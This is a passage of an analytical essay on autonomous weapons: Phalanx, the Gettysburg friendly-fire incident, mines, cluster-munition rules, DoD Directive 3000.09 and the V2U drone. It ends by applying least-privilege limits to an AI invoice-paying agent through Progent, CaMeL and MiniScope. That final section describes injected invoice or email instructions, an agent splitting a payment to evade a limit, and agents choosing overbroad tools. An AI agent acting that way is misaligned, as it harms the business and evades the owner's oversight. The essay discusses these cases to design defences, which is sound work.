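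Later versions of Phalanx have infrared and video cameras aligned with the gun. The War Zone notes that these help a crew see what the gun is pointing at. The cameras add some evidence of a target's identity, which speed and direction don't provide, as long as someone has time to look at the picture.

### A missile one mile away: USS Gravely

In January 2024 the American destroyer Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a cruise missile that the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had fired into the Red Sea. The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* (2024), citing CNN, reports that the missile came within a mile of the ship. American destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more. A missile flying at 600 knots would hit a ship one nautical mile away in six seconds.

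Officials did not say how the missile got past the outer defences, which mode the gun was in or whether anyone gave an order to fire. The case is good evidence that the gun can hit a real missile in combat. A crew that had followed the missile for a minute could have been ready to give the order, so the speed required does not prove that the gun was in automatic mode.

### When people do the classifying: USS Gettysburg

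Requiring a person to approve each shot is one remedy for a gun that can't tell friend from foe, but it doesn't always prevent friendly fire. In December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American jet after people had approved the shot. The ship fired an SM-2, a missile with a much longer range than a Phalanx, so its crew had more time to wait than a Phalanx crew would.

The Gettysburg was directing air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. On the evening of 21 December the carrier's jets attacked Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis answered with missiles and drones. An official told The War Zone that the carrier group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*). Late that night two F/A-18 Super Hornets were returning to the carrier.

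*Anatomy of a Fratricide*, by the Indian Air Force officer Dhruv Shukla, reconstructs what happened next from the Navy's redacted investigation. The cruiser detected the two jets at 11:23 p.m. Greenwich time and fired at the first about a minute later. Three people took part in the decision: the officer in charge of air defence, the tactical action officer and the captain. The first jet was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots and had already checked in with the carrier for landing. Its crew ejected. About 40 seconds after the first shot, the ship fired at the second jet. Its pilot accelerated, and the missile burned out and passed one or two plane lengths behind. The cruiser had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

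The crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. Their displays labelled both jets "unknown", and they believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. They were applying much the same target class as a Phalanx does, fast incoming objects. On a night of real missile attacks, speed and direction seemed to be enough for them to identify the jets as missiles.

Several things that should have identified the jets had failed or were missing:

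- The ship's IFF equipment had broken down about eleven times a day in the previous week, and five times in the five hours before the shooting. The crew had not reported those five failures to the rest of the group.
- Link 16, the data network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening and was unreliable before that.
- A helicopter landing on the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage, and the radar on the group's early-warning aircraft was faulty, as The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports.
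- The watch had just changed, and the new watch did not know that the IFF was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025).

The last point probably mattered most, because a crew that knows its IFF is broken can discount a missing reply. This crew took the lack of a reply as a sign that the jets were hostile, much as the Patriot crew in Kuwait had.

All three people relied on the same displays, so their approvals were no more independent than the Patriot battery's checks and added little safety beyond a single approval.

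The investigators did not excuse the crew on these grounds. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), they called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting. For example, the carrier was in contact with the first jet as it came in to land. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup", meaning colleagues stepping in when they see a mistake. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had taken no part in planning the strike. Shukla reports that its crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing, without the plan for the defending aircraft.

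The group worked by what the Navy calls command by negation, in which a subordinate may act unless a superior objects. A crew supervises a gun in automatic mode the same way, and both arrangements have the same weakness, which is that the supervisor has to notice an error and object in time. The investigators thought the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. To do so, the admiral would have had to understand the first one within 40 seconds, less time than a Phalanx crew has with the 600-knot missile. Air Force Times reports that someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, and that the officer running the carrier group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that people on the ship ignored or did not hear calls to stop.

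Human approval should lower *e*, the chance of engaging an object that fits the target class, in the formula for wrongful engagements. The Gettysburg's crew targeted three friendly jets and fired at two. Three cases from one night can't give a general rate, and the crew may have held fire on the third jet because someone finally recognised it, but *e* was clearly well above zero.

This doesn't show that a machine would have done better, because an automatic system with the same broken IFF might have fired at all three. Human approval helps when the person has information that the machine lacks, such as the time a flight is due back, and the Gettysburg's crew didn't have it. The Navy found that the IFF fault also affected other types of ship, and by December 2025 it had spent more than $55 million correcting problems in the Aegis combat system, which links a ship's sensors and weapons. It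 also began 15 training initiatives. A reviewer who relies on human approval should ask what information the person will have that the machine lacks, and how the person will learn that a source of information has failed.

The crew of the German frigate Hessen made the same kind of mistake in the Red Sea as the Gettysburg's crew. In February 2024 they fired two missiles at an American drone they couldn't identify. The human check had failed to protect the drone, but both missiles missed because of a technical error, according to The Maritime Executive's *USS Gettysburg Shoots Down F/A-18 Fighter in Friendly Fire Incident*.

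### What an error rate would need

The five main cases differ in what triggered the weapon and in who decided to fire.

| Ship | What fitted the class, or seemed to | Mode | Who decided to fire | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark, 1987 | Two Exocet missiles | Standby | Nobody | No shots; 37 sailors killed |
| Jarrett, 1991 | Friendly chaff | Automatic | Nobody; the gun fired by itself | About four rounds hit the Missouri |
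| Yugiri, 1996 | Aircraft towing the target | Manual | Gunnery officer | Aircraft lost, crew survived |
| Gravely, 2024 | Houthi cruise missile | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Missile destroyed |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Two friendly jets | Crew-ordered missiles, no Phalanx | Captain, advised by two officers | One jet lost, one narrowly missed |

Phalanx has been at sea since 1980, and by 2009 every class of American warship and 23 allied navies had it. Two well-documented cases of a Phalanx hitting its own side are few for a weapon used so long and so widely, and only the Jarrett's gun was in automatic mode. Supporters of narrow classes can fairly cite this record. But the public accounts of these incidents don't give how many hours guns have spent in automatic mode, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them.

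The estimated error rate could change greatly depending on the missing number of hours. If the Jarrett's burst was the only wrongful engagement in automatic mode, a million hours of use would give an estimate of one error per million hours, while 10,000 hours would give a rate 100 times higher. Even with an exact count of hours, the uncertainty would be wide because the estimate would rest on a single event. The 95% confidence interval would run from about a fortieth of the estimate to more than five times it.

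Crews also choose when to use automatic mode. If they mostly switch it on when no friendly aircraft are near, the list of wrongful engagements is short partly because they are cautious, and a navy that left its guns in automatic mode near a busy carrier should expect more. That caution also contributed to the missile strike on the Stark, which a count of wrongful engagements doesn't include.

Published counts of successes also leave out failures. The US Army uses a land version of Phalanx against rockets and mortar shells. According to NavWeaps, a spokesman for Raytheon, the manufacturer, said the system had defeated 105 attacks. The figure comes without a count of the attacks that got through or the times the gun locked on to a friendly aircraft.

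To settle the matter, navies would need to count approaches as well as hours, because an hour when nothing approaches doesn't test the system. For each friendly or civilian aircraft that came within 10 miles, they would record the mode, the speed limits, whether the track met the criteria, whether the crew intervened and whether the gun fired. They would also record every real missile that arrived while the gun was in standby. Near misses would be especially useful because there should be many more of them than accidents.

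A navy could collect much of this by running its guns in automatic mode with empty magazines during ordinary flying and logging each time the software would have opened fire. If 300 typical approaches by friendly aircraft produced no such entry, the true rate would probably be below 1% of approaches. The trial should include landings, aircraft in formation and neighbouring ships releasing chaff, as well as target drones to count how often the software would fail to engage them. Crews could then judge the same tracks, sometimes with an IFF fault they haven't been told about.

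## Adding limits on place, time, number of shots and supervision

The Phalanx gun can't distinguish a friendly jet from a missile, yet there are only two well-documented cases of it hitting its own side. Its narrow target class doesn't fully explain this record. The gun also stays on its ship and opens fire at about two miles, few civilians come that close to a warship in a fight, and the crew can switch it off.

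Most other autonomous weapons in use today also operate away from civilians and under supervision. The ICRC says that many of them can't move, and that armed forces sometimes put up barriers to keep civilians out. Since narrow target classes and tight conditions usually occur together, weapons that have only one of them are more useful for judging the effect of each.

The table compares six weapons. A sensor-fuzed submunition is a small explosive that a shell or bomb releases in the air. It scans the ground as it falls and fires at a vehicle whose heat pattern it recognises. The V2U is a Russian drone that uses a camera to pick targets, and its entries in the table are based on Ukrainian accounts.

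| Weapon | Target class | Active time | Area | Shots | Supervision | Civilians present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Enemy soldiers | No end date, unless it has a timer | The spot where it lies | One | None | Often, above all after the war |
| Anti-vehicle mine | Military vehicles | No end date, unless it has a timer | The spot where it lies | One | None | Often, on roads |
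| Sensor-fuzed submunition | Armoured vehicles | While it falls | The ground below it | One | None after firing | Depends on where the army fires |
| Harpy | Radars | Up to nine hours | A search area set by a person | One | None in autonomous mode | Depends on the search area |
| Phalanx | Fast objects closing on the ship | As long as the crew leaves it in automatic mode | About two miles around the ship | Many, until the magazine is empty | Crew can stop it | Usually few |
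| V2U | Apparently vehicles | One flight | Not public | One per drone, but drones attack in groups | None reported | Apparently yes |

The Phalanx has a fairly loose target class, which includes friendly jets, but it operates under tight conditions. Moyes, writing for Article 36, expects that a cruder target profile may need stricter control over where the weapon operates. The anti-vehicle mine is closer to the opposite case. Its higher trigger weight excludes most people on foot, but like the anti-personnel mine it has no time limit, so a bus can set it off years after military vehicles have left the area.

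The Harpy would be the best test of whether a narrow target class is enough, because in autonomous mode it searches for hours without supervision. But it is unclear whether any army has used that mode. Comparing six weapons with different users can't settle the question, but it suggests that much of the containment came from the limits on place, time, number of shots and supervision.

### Mines

An article from CEPA, a research institute in Washington, distinguishes automatic weapons from autonomous ones and counts mines as automatic. It calls automatic weapons predictable because they cannot depart from their programmed function. A mine's trigger is predictable in this sense, since enough weight on the plate sets it off every time, but the soldier who lays the mine can't predict who will step on it or in which year.

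Suppose an army lays 1,000 mines, and every month something sets off 2% of those still live. When the war ends a year later, 215 have exploded and 785 are still live. Those 785 work as well as they did on the first day, but no enemy soldiers remain, so whatever sets them off will not be an intended target. A better target profile would help only if it could detect that the war was over.

A timer that destroys each mine after a month solves this, but to hold the same ground for a year, the army has to lay a new field every month, which takes 12,000 mines instead of 1,000. If the timer fails in one mine in 20, about 530 live mines will be left when the war ends, a modest improvement on the 785 left without timers. Suppose each mine also needs a battery to fire, and the battery runs down soon after the month ends. If this backup also fails in one mine in 20, independently of the timer, only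 about 26 live mines will remain.

Weapons treaties have included time limits for more than a century. A 1907 convention on naval mines allowed drifting contact mines only if they became harmless within an hour after the user lost control of them. States agreed on a first set of landmine restrictions in 1980, soon found them inadequate, and adopted stricter ones in 1996. The ICRC lists the main measures in the 1996 rules as fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay live. In 1997, most states gave up on restricting anti-personnel mines and banned them.

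The ICRC concludes from this that precautions were not enough. The 1996 rules had not yet come into force when states adopted the ban, so nobody knew how well they would work. There was still good reason to doubt them, because fences and patrols lapse when the army maintaining them retreats. The ICRC credits the ban with greatly reducing the number of mine victims, although some military powers have refused to join it.

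The target class clearly mattered to states, because they accepted anti-vehicle mines under some conditions but would not accept anti-personnel mines under any.

### The cluster-munition exemption

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters smaller explosives over an area. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, a 2008 treaty, bans these weapons among its members. Its definition leaves out any munition that meets all of these conditions:

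- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than 4 kg.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic mechanism that destroys it.
- Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

Some sensor-fuzed weapons qualify. Only the third condition is about recognising a target. The others are partly explained by the treaty's stated purpose for the conditions, which is to avoid indiscriminate effects over an area and the danger from unexploded submunitions. Good recognition reduces the first danger but not the second, because a submunition that finds no target, or whose sensor breaks, still lands somewhere with its explosive inside. The self-destruction mechanism destroys most of these, and the deactivating feature is a backup, like the battery in the mine example.

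The limit on the number of shots matters when recognition fails altogether. In the formula for expected wrongful engagements, a high chance of false fits raises the total, but never above the number of shots. A munition with nine submunitions can cause at most nine wrongful engagements, whereas some older cluster munitions carried hundreds of bomblets. The minimum weight also rules out the small bomblets that made such large numbers possible.

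Inspectors can verify the number and weight by examining the munition on a bench. They need field trials to verify recognition, and new enemy camouflage can make the results out of date. The number and weight limits are therefore easier to enforce, though that may not be why the treaty's drafters included them.

Legal commentators cited by the ICRC take the word "object" in the third condition to mean that the exemption is for weapons against vehicles and equipment, not people.

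The exemption caps the number of submunitions in each munition, not in the whole attack, so a battery that fires 50 shells with two submunitions each releases 100 of them. The five conditions also do not restrict where the army may fire, so civilians have to rely on the general law of armed conflict for that protection.

### The ICRC's combination

The ICRC's proposals for autonomous weapons would close both parts of this gap. The ICRC wants a new treaty to restrict target types and to limit how long a weapon operates, over what area, and how many times it may strike. Users could activate a weapon only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Where feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. Otherwise, the weapon would have to destroy or neutralise itself.

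The effects of limits on time and area multiply. If possible targets appear at an even rate across a region, the number a weapon encounters is proportional to the area it searches multiplied by the search time. A drone that watches 10 square kilometres for one hour will encounter one-sixtieth as many as a drone that watches 100 square kilometres for six hours. Expected false positives fall by the same factor, even with the same sensor.

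The ICRC says that a self-deactivation mechanism does not by itself fulfil a commander's duty to take precautions. It also says that if a weapon strikes too fast for anyone to intervene, the law may require the commander to use another weapon that leaves time to protect civilians, where feasible.

### Directive 3000.09

American policy uses some of the same limits to decide how much scrutiny a weapon gets. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three to approve it again before the armed forces field it. A weapon can skip this review if an operator supervises it, its targets are equipment and not people, and it is for local defence of a base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against attacks that are very fast or come in large numbers.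 A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations.

A Phalanx on a crewed warship appears to fit this exemption. A Harpy in autonomous mode would not, because it searches for radars and nobody supervises it. Exempt weapons must still be tested, pass a legal review and go through the ordinary approval process.

A narrow target class does not by itself exempt a weapon from the senior review. Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if an operator has selected the individual targets or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A type of target, such as one model of tank, is not a specific target group. So a weapon that may attack any tank of a single model counts as autonomous and needs the senior review unless one of the exemptions applies. The directive is clearer on this point than the draft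 UN text, under which all the radars in a valley could be called a group.

Other parts of the directive are looser. "Local" defence can include a networked weapon located away from the base it protects. The directive sets no figures for time or area. It requires only that a weapon finish its attacks within the period and region its commander intended or, if it can't, that it stop or seek operator input. The directive also excludes mines, which have the worst humanitarian record of any autonomous weapon, so these reviewers never assess them, though other rules apply.

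There is little public evidence of how strict the senior review is. Breaking Defense (2023) quotes a spokesperson who told the publication in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Perhaps no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or some had received waivers, which the deputy secretary of defense can grant for urgent military need. According to ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days and to state the reasons for the waiver and how long it is expected to last.

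On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision schedule. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* asked whether the present definitions are fine-grained enough for different kinds of target group. The deadline was 3 September, so a reviewer should check whether a new text has replaced the 2023 version.

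Senator Ruben Gallego fears that the revision will weaken the limits. In a letter quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he credits the directive with keeping weapons within a set area, letting people stop them, and making them robust against manipulation. Gallego (2026) also describes a motive for deception that the radar cases lacked. If an American weapon hits the wrong thing in an allied country, that country might stop letting the United States use its bases or airspace, so an adversary could gain a lot by provoking such an accident. Fielding a weapon in haste would make the accident easier to provoke.

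By July, a U.S. Senate panel had approved provisions on autonomous weapons, but they were not yet law, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### How a class widens

The ICRC warns that armed forces are loosening the constraints on where they use autonomous weapons and what they use them against. It points to a broader range of targets and to offensive systems such as loitering munitions, whereas earlier systems mostly defended a ship or a base.

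The V2U, a Russian drone, may be the clearest example so far. flyingpenguin's *Kherson Killer Robots Versus the Four Human Safari Defenses*, a post on a commentator's blog, summarises what Ukrainian officials and analysts have said about it. Ukraine's Defence Intelligence took one apart and reported in June 2025 that it searches for and selects targets by itself. It carries a small commercial computer and a drive that stores data for matching targets and terrain. Russia first used it in combat in February 2025, in the Sumy region. Ukrainian analysts say that it does not distinguish military equipment from a civilian bus, and that one V2U hit a public toilet instead of a vehicle.

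This evidence is second-hand and comes from one side in the war. It doesn't include the number of V2Us flown or the share that hit military targets, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it. It also doesn't show why the errors happened. The software may be poor, or its users may have set a low threshold because they didn't mind hitting a bus. The same post cites a UN commission's finding that Russian drone attacks on civilians in Kherson province were part of a coordinated state policy. That finding is not about the V2U, but it is relevant because a target class protects civilians only if the people who define it want to spare them.

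Other drones with cameras leave the choice of target to a person. With Ukraine's TFL-1 module, an operator flies the drone close to the target and the software steers only the last 500 metres. A UN report suggested that the Turkish Kargu-2 might have attacked people autonomously in Libya in 2020. But CEPA writes that the UN panel had no evidence of this and that the manufacturer says an operator must order each attack. Outsiders would find it hard to tell from wreckage whether a person or the software chose the target, because a camera and a computer can support either arrangement.

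Several pressures push a target class wider once a weapon is in service. The most common comes from missed targets, which a narrow profile makes more likely. Users will hear about these misses because a tank that the drone missed keeps fighting, but they may never hear about a bus that it hit behind enemy lines. Engineers who adjust the threshold in response to complaints will therefore tend to lower it, even if nobody has decided to accept more false positives.

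Enemy tactics can remove the other limits without changing the target class. Ukrainian jamming disrupts satellite navigation and the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Some Russian units replaced the radio with a fibre-optic cable, which is immune to jamming but can break and limits the drone's range. The V2U compares its camera picture with stored terrain and needs no link, which solves the jamming problem but leaves nobody able to call off the attack.

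Hardware also limits what a weapon can target. A Harpy's seeker detects only radio emissions, so no software update could make it target buses. A camera can detect a radar, a truck or a person, and changing the target class may require only new training data. flyingpenguin reports that Ukrainians recovered a Molniya, another Russian drone, with a combination of camera and onboard computer previously seen only on the V2U. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's military, believes that Russia is using the V2U to train its neural network.

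Directive 3000.09 requires tests to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram a weapon's AI. This is sensible, because a fault like the Patriot's broad criteria should not take years to correct, but quick reprogramming also makes it easy to add targets. The directive guards against this by requiring a new senior review when a weapon's algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from those already approved. Several small updates could each fall short of that standard but together produce a different weapon. Reviewers can avoid this by comparing each update with the originally approved version rather than the previous one.

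### What the limits cost, and which ones hold

Each of these limits takes away something soldiers want. If an army let its Harpys search for only one hour, it would need nine in succession to cover the nine hours that one covers now, and a radar crew could wait out a single drone much more easily. A low cap on the number of bursts would make a Phalanx useless against several missiles at once. Supervision requires a link that the enemy may jam. A ban on use near civilians would keep autonomous weapons out of most towns, and an enemy could move its launchers there.

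The Department of Defense accepts some risk for this reason. Its directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, and notes that a weapon that never fired would have the lowest risk. A former Pentagon official whose office rewrote the directive adds in War on the Rocks that a rule can also restrict more than its text requires. Many people in the department wrongly believed that the 2012 version prohibited autonomous weapons, and the official says such myths have held back development.

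CEPA cites existing limits as an argument against a complete ban. A person sets the Harpy's search area and radio frequencies in advance, so its behaviour stays predictable, though it could still cause collateral damage. CEPA expects armies to confine autonomous weapons in general to limited uses, and thinks this partly reduces their risks, including collateral damage. The ICRC would agree that the limits help, but it wants them in a treaty because armies can otherwise drop them when they become inconvenient, as the V2U's designers seem to have done with supervision.

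Since the limits have drawbacks, a reviewer should know which of them still work when target recognition fails. One way to find out is to assume that the weapon treats everything it encounters as a target, and then check which limits still restrict it.

- **Fuel, range and ammunition** hold completely. A drone with one warhead explodes once, somewhere within reach of its launch point.
- **Timers and self-destruction** hold except when the mechanism fails, so their failure rate needs testing separately from the sensor's.
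- **Forbidden zones** hold only while the weapon knows where it is. On a drone like the V2U, the same camera and computer handle both navigation and targeting, so one fault could defeat both.
- **Supervision** holds if the person has a working link, enough time, and information that doesn't come from the weapon. The crew of the Gettysburg lacked the last of these.
- **Keeping civilians away** does not prevent errors, but it reduces what they cost. It gives no protection to friendly forces, and it ends when the civilians come back.

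Even limits that hold completely apply to only one weapon at a time. A mine also fires only once, and the harm came from laying mines in huge numbers and leaving them live. Cheap drones could also be used in huge numbers, since the V2U's computer sells for about 380 dollars. If an army launches 10,000 drones with one warhead each, the limit still allows up to 10,000 mistakes, so a reviewer needs to ask how many weapons the army plans to use as well as what each one can do.

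## Writing a narrow set of permissions for an AI agent

Software can check an AI agent's actions more exactly than a missile's seeker can check a radar. A payment reaches the bank as an account number and an amount, and a simple program can compare both with a written rule. The agent still has to judge from an email whether a bill is genuine, and can get it wrong. So a reviewer can follow the same steps as for a weapon: choose the tasks, set the criteria, and ask which limits would still hold if the agent misjudged everything it read.

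Take a small company whose agent reads the invoices that arrive by email and pays them.

### Layers of permission

The company first has to choose the agent's tools. This agent needs to read email, look up suppliers and make payments, but not send email or edit the supplier list. The company can't leave the choice to the agent, because agents often pick a stronger tool than the job requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents did this more than 30% of the time.

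Limiting an agent to a few tools is not enough, because a payment tool can normally pay anyone any amount. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and concluded that least privilege has to apply at several further levels. These include the arguments of each call, such as the payee and the amount, and the data a tool returns, since an agent that pays bills has no reason to see staff salaries. If the agent hands part of the job to a second agent, the second should get no more authority than its part requires.

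A permission that was right at the start of a job may be wrong later, after the user has changed the instructions or the job is finished. *CreepScope* (2026) separates permissions that an agent needed once and still holds from permissions it never needed. Removing permissions that are no longer needed takes an expiry date or someone who cancels them after use. A better list at the start would leave out those the agent never needed.

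The last layer is a person's approval. Surapani and colleagues would let agents do low-risk reading with a narrow credential and a log, but require fresh approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. If the company applied this strictly, the invoice agent could do little except prepare payments for someone else to approve. The company can instead approve small, routine payments in advance and have the bookkeeper decide on the rest.

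| Layer | The invoice agent's permission |
|---|---|
| Tools | Read invoices, look up suppliers, make payments |
| Data | The invoice inbox and the supplier list, which it can't edit |
| Payee | Only bank accounts already on the supplier list |
| Amount | At most €2,000 for each payment |
| Frequency | At most 20 payments a day |
| Time | Expires every night, and the bookkeeper renews it each morning |
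| Approval | The bookkeeper decides on anything outside these limits |

The agent can pay out at most 20 × €2,000 = €40,000 a day. This limit holds regardless of the agent's reasoning, even if every invoice it reads is forged.

The calculation holds only if the program that counts payments runs outside the agent and includes payments made by any second agent. The payee rule must compare account numbers, because a forger can pair a real supplier's name with a different account number. The agent must also have no other way to pay.

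Nightly expiry stops the agent from using two days' limits back to back. If the count reset at midnight and the permission stayed open, the agent could make 20 payments just before midnight and 20 just after, paying out €80,000 within minutes. Expiry also limits how long a fault can last, but only if the bookkeeper checks the previous day's payments before renewing the permission. If it renewed automatically and nobody noticed a fault for five days, the loss could reach €200,000.

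### What tighter limits stop

Suppose the company receives ten invoices totalling €4,000 on an ordinary day. On the last day of the month it receives 18 totalling €9,000, including an accountant's bill for €1,800. The table changes one term at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Largest loss in a day | Legitimate jobs that stop or wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | €40,000 | Invoices above €2,000 and new suppliers |
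| At most €500 each | €10,000 | The accountant's bill and every other invoice above €500 |
| At most five a day | €10,000 | Five of the ten invoices on an ordinary day |
| Only suppliers with a contract | €40,000 | One-off jobs, such as a plumber's repair |
| Expires at noon | €40,000 | Invoices that arrive in the afternoon |
| Also at most €5,000 a day in total | €5,000 | About €4,000 of the month-end invoices |

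The first two changes reduce the largest loss equally, but the €500 limit only sends a few large bills to the bookkeeper, whereas the limit of five payments creates a backlog that grows every working day. However, the agent could get around the €500 limit by paying the accountant's €1,800 bill in four instalments of €450. The €10,000 maximum would still hold, but the bookkeeper would never see the bill.

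Restricting the payees doesn't change the €40,000 maximum, but it does limit who could receive the money. A company can probably recover an overpayment from a supplier it has a contract with, but probably not from a stranger. An earlier expiry doesn't change the maximum either, because software can make 20 payments in a minute.

The daily total works best here. It cuts the largest loss by seven-eighths and affects none of the invoices on an ordinary day. The original limits allow ten times as much spending as an ordinary day requires, because the maximum is the largest likely payment multiplied by the largest likely number of payments, and the two rarely occur together.

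Within any of these limits, the agent is still the confused deputy that Hardy described, and a forged or duplicate bill can get through.

### Fixed scopes, derived scopes and instructions

The company's table is a fixed scope, written in advance and applied to every job. A fixed scope is easy to inspect, but it has to be wide enough for the busiest day and the most unusual legitimate request. Software works out a derived scope from each request. If the bookkeeper asks the agent to pay this month's bakery bill, the agent needs permission for one payment to one account, and permission for the other 19 payments would be excess.

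The company could also write "never pay more than €2,000" in the agent's prompt, but this wouldn't enforce the limit, because the model obeys an instruction only with some probability. Surapani and colleagues accept that training models to follow such instructions makes unauthorised actions rarer, and they would keep this training as a first filter. Enforcing the limit requires a separate program that receives each proposed action and can block it.

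Surapani and colleagues describe six places to put a program that checks an agent's actions, from just beside the model to inside the service that carries out the action. They recommend checks at several of these points. A program near the model can read the user's request, but the agent may be able to bypass the program. A bank, for example, can refuse any payment, but it may receive only a valid credential and no information about what the user asked for.

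### Progent and CaMeL

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) derives permissions for each request. It writes them as rules about tool names and arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. One rule might allow payments only to the bakery's account and only up to €300. An ordinary program checks each call against the rules, so the same call always gets the same decision.

Nobody could write new rules by hand for every request, so a language model drafts them. The first draft uses only the user's request and the list of tools, so text in an invoice can't influence it. The model may propose changes as the agent gathers more information. For example, the agent may have to read the bakery's email to find the amount.

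A second program, called an SMT solver, then compares the old and new rules. It checks whether every call that the new rules allow was already allowed by the old ones. In symbols, if *A(P)* is the set of calls that rules *P* allow, the solver checks whether

*A(new) ⊆ A(old)*

A change to an agent's rules that only removes permissions takes effect at once. If the new rules allow even one call that the old rules didn't, the change needs approval. Replacing one payee with another therefore needs approval, even though the number of payees stays the same. In one set of simulated office tasks, 6% of changes needed approval.

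So a forged invoice may trick the model into proposing a new payee, but it can't add one silently. The strength of this protection depends on who approves expansions. A user can set Progent to refuse every expansion, ask a person, or accept everything, and under the last setting the solver's check gives no protection. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand.

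Progent can also place fixed rules above the ones derived for each request. The company could forbid all payments over €2,000, and no derived rule could override this. The combination suits the invoice agent well, because the derived rules can be tight when the agent needs few permissions, and the fixed rules still limit the damage if a derived rule is wrong.

CaMeL, also from 2025, turns the user's command into a program in a restricted language similar to Python, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. A special interpreter runs the program and records the origin of every value. For the invoice agent, the program might read each invoice, take out the account and the amount, and make a payment. Text in an invoice can't add a step that forwards the inbox to a stranger.

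An invoice can still supply a false account number, because reading account numbers is part of the program. CaMeL checks where the data in each tool call came from, so a rule could refuse any account number that appears only in an email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends using a language designed for security instead, because the features CaMeL's language inherits from Python make a program hard to analyse before it runs.

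### MiniScope: permissions in the style of a phone

Both designs need someone or something to write rules. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by using permissions that online services have already defined. When a person connects an app to a Google account, Google asks them to approve certain scopes through a standard called OAuth. Each scope covers a set of methods, which are individual operations such as reading or deleting a message.

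MiniScope takes the list of methods for each scope from the service's public documentation and arranges the scopes in a hierarchy. Scope A goes below scope B if B allows everything that A allows. Scope names are a poor guide to this order. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading events sounds broader than the scope for reading public events but covers fewer methods.

When the agent receives a request, it submits a plan that lists the methods it wants to call. MiniScope then looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan, where a scope's cost is the number of methods it allows:

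*minimise the sum of cost(v) × x(v), so that at least one chosen scope covers each planned call*

Here *x(v)* is 1 if MiniScope chooses scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't. Taking the narrowest scope for each call doesn't always give the agent the fewest methods. Suppose a plan needs two calls. The narrowest scope for the first allows two methods, the narrowest for the second allows three others, and a single scope that covers both calls allows four. Choosing call by call would give the agent five methods instead of four. This can matter in practice, since more than one branch of the hierarchy covers 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods.

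If the agent lacks a scope it needs, MiniScope prompts the user with four choices modelled on phone permissions: always allow, allow once, allow for this session, or don't allow. The agent never holds the user's real credentials. It attaches a session token to each call, and a checker replaces the token with the real credential only if the user has granted the scope that call needs.

Zhu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to answer an email about an event and grants it permission to read mail. The email contains text telling the agent to delete the message after replying, and the agent adds this to its plan. Deleting requires a much broader scope, so MiniScope asks the user for permission again. This gives the user a chance to question why answering an email requires permission to delete.

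Zhu and colleagues also used the method to compare the scopes that ChatGPT and Claude request when connecting to other services with the scopes their advertised functions need. Six connections requested excess permissions. ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested access to 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. The extra methods could change and delete emails, although the product only offered to read them.

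For the invoice agent, MiniScope's scopes are too coarse. A bank might offer one scope for reading balances and another for making payments. Once the bookkeeper allows payments, MiniScope doesn't check the payee or the amount, so a forged account number triggers no new question. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't protect against misuse inside a granted scope. They suggest adding limits on arguments, but worry that users asked too many detailed questions will approve everything without reading it. When they simulated three months of Gmail use, the rate of confirmation requests was already between 18% and 60%, depending on the type of user.

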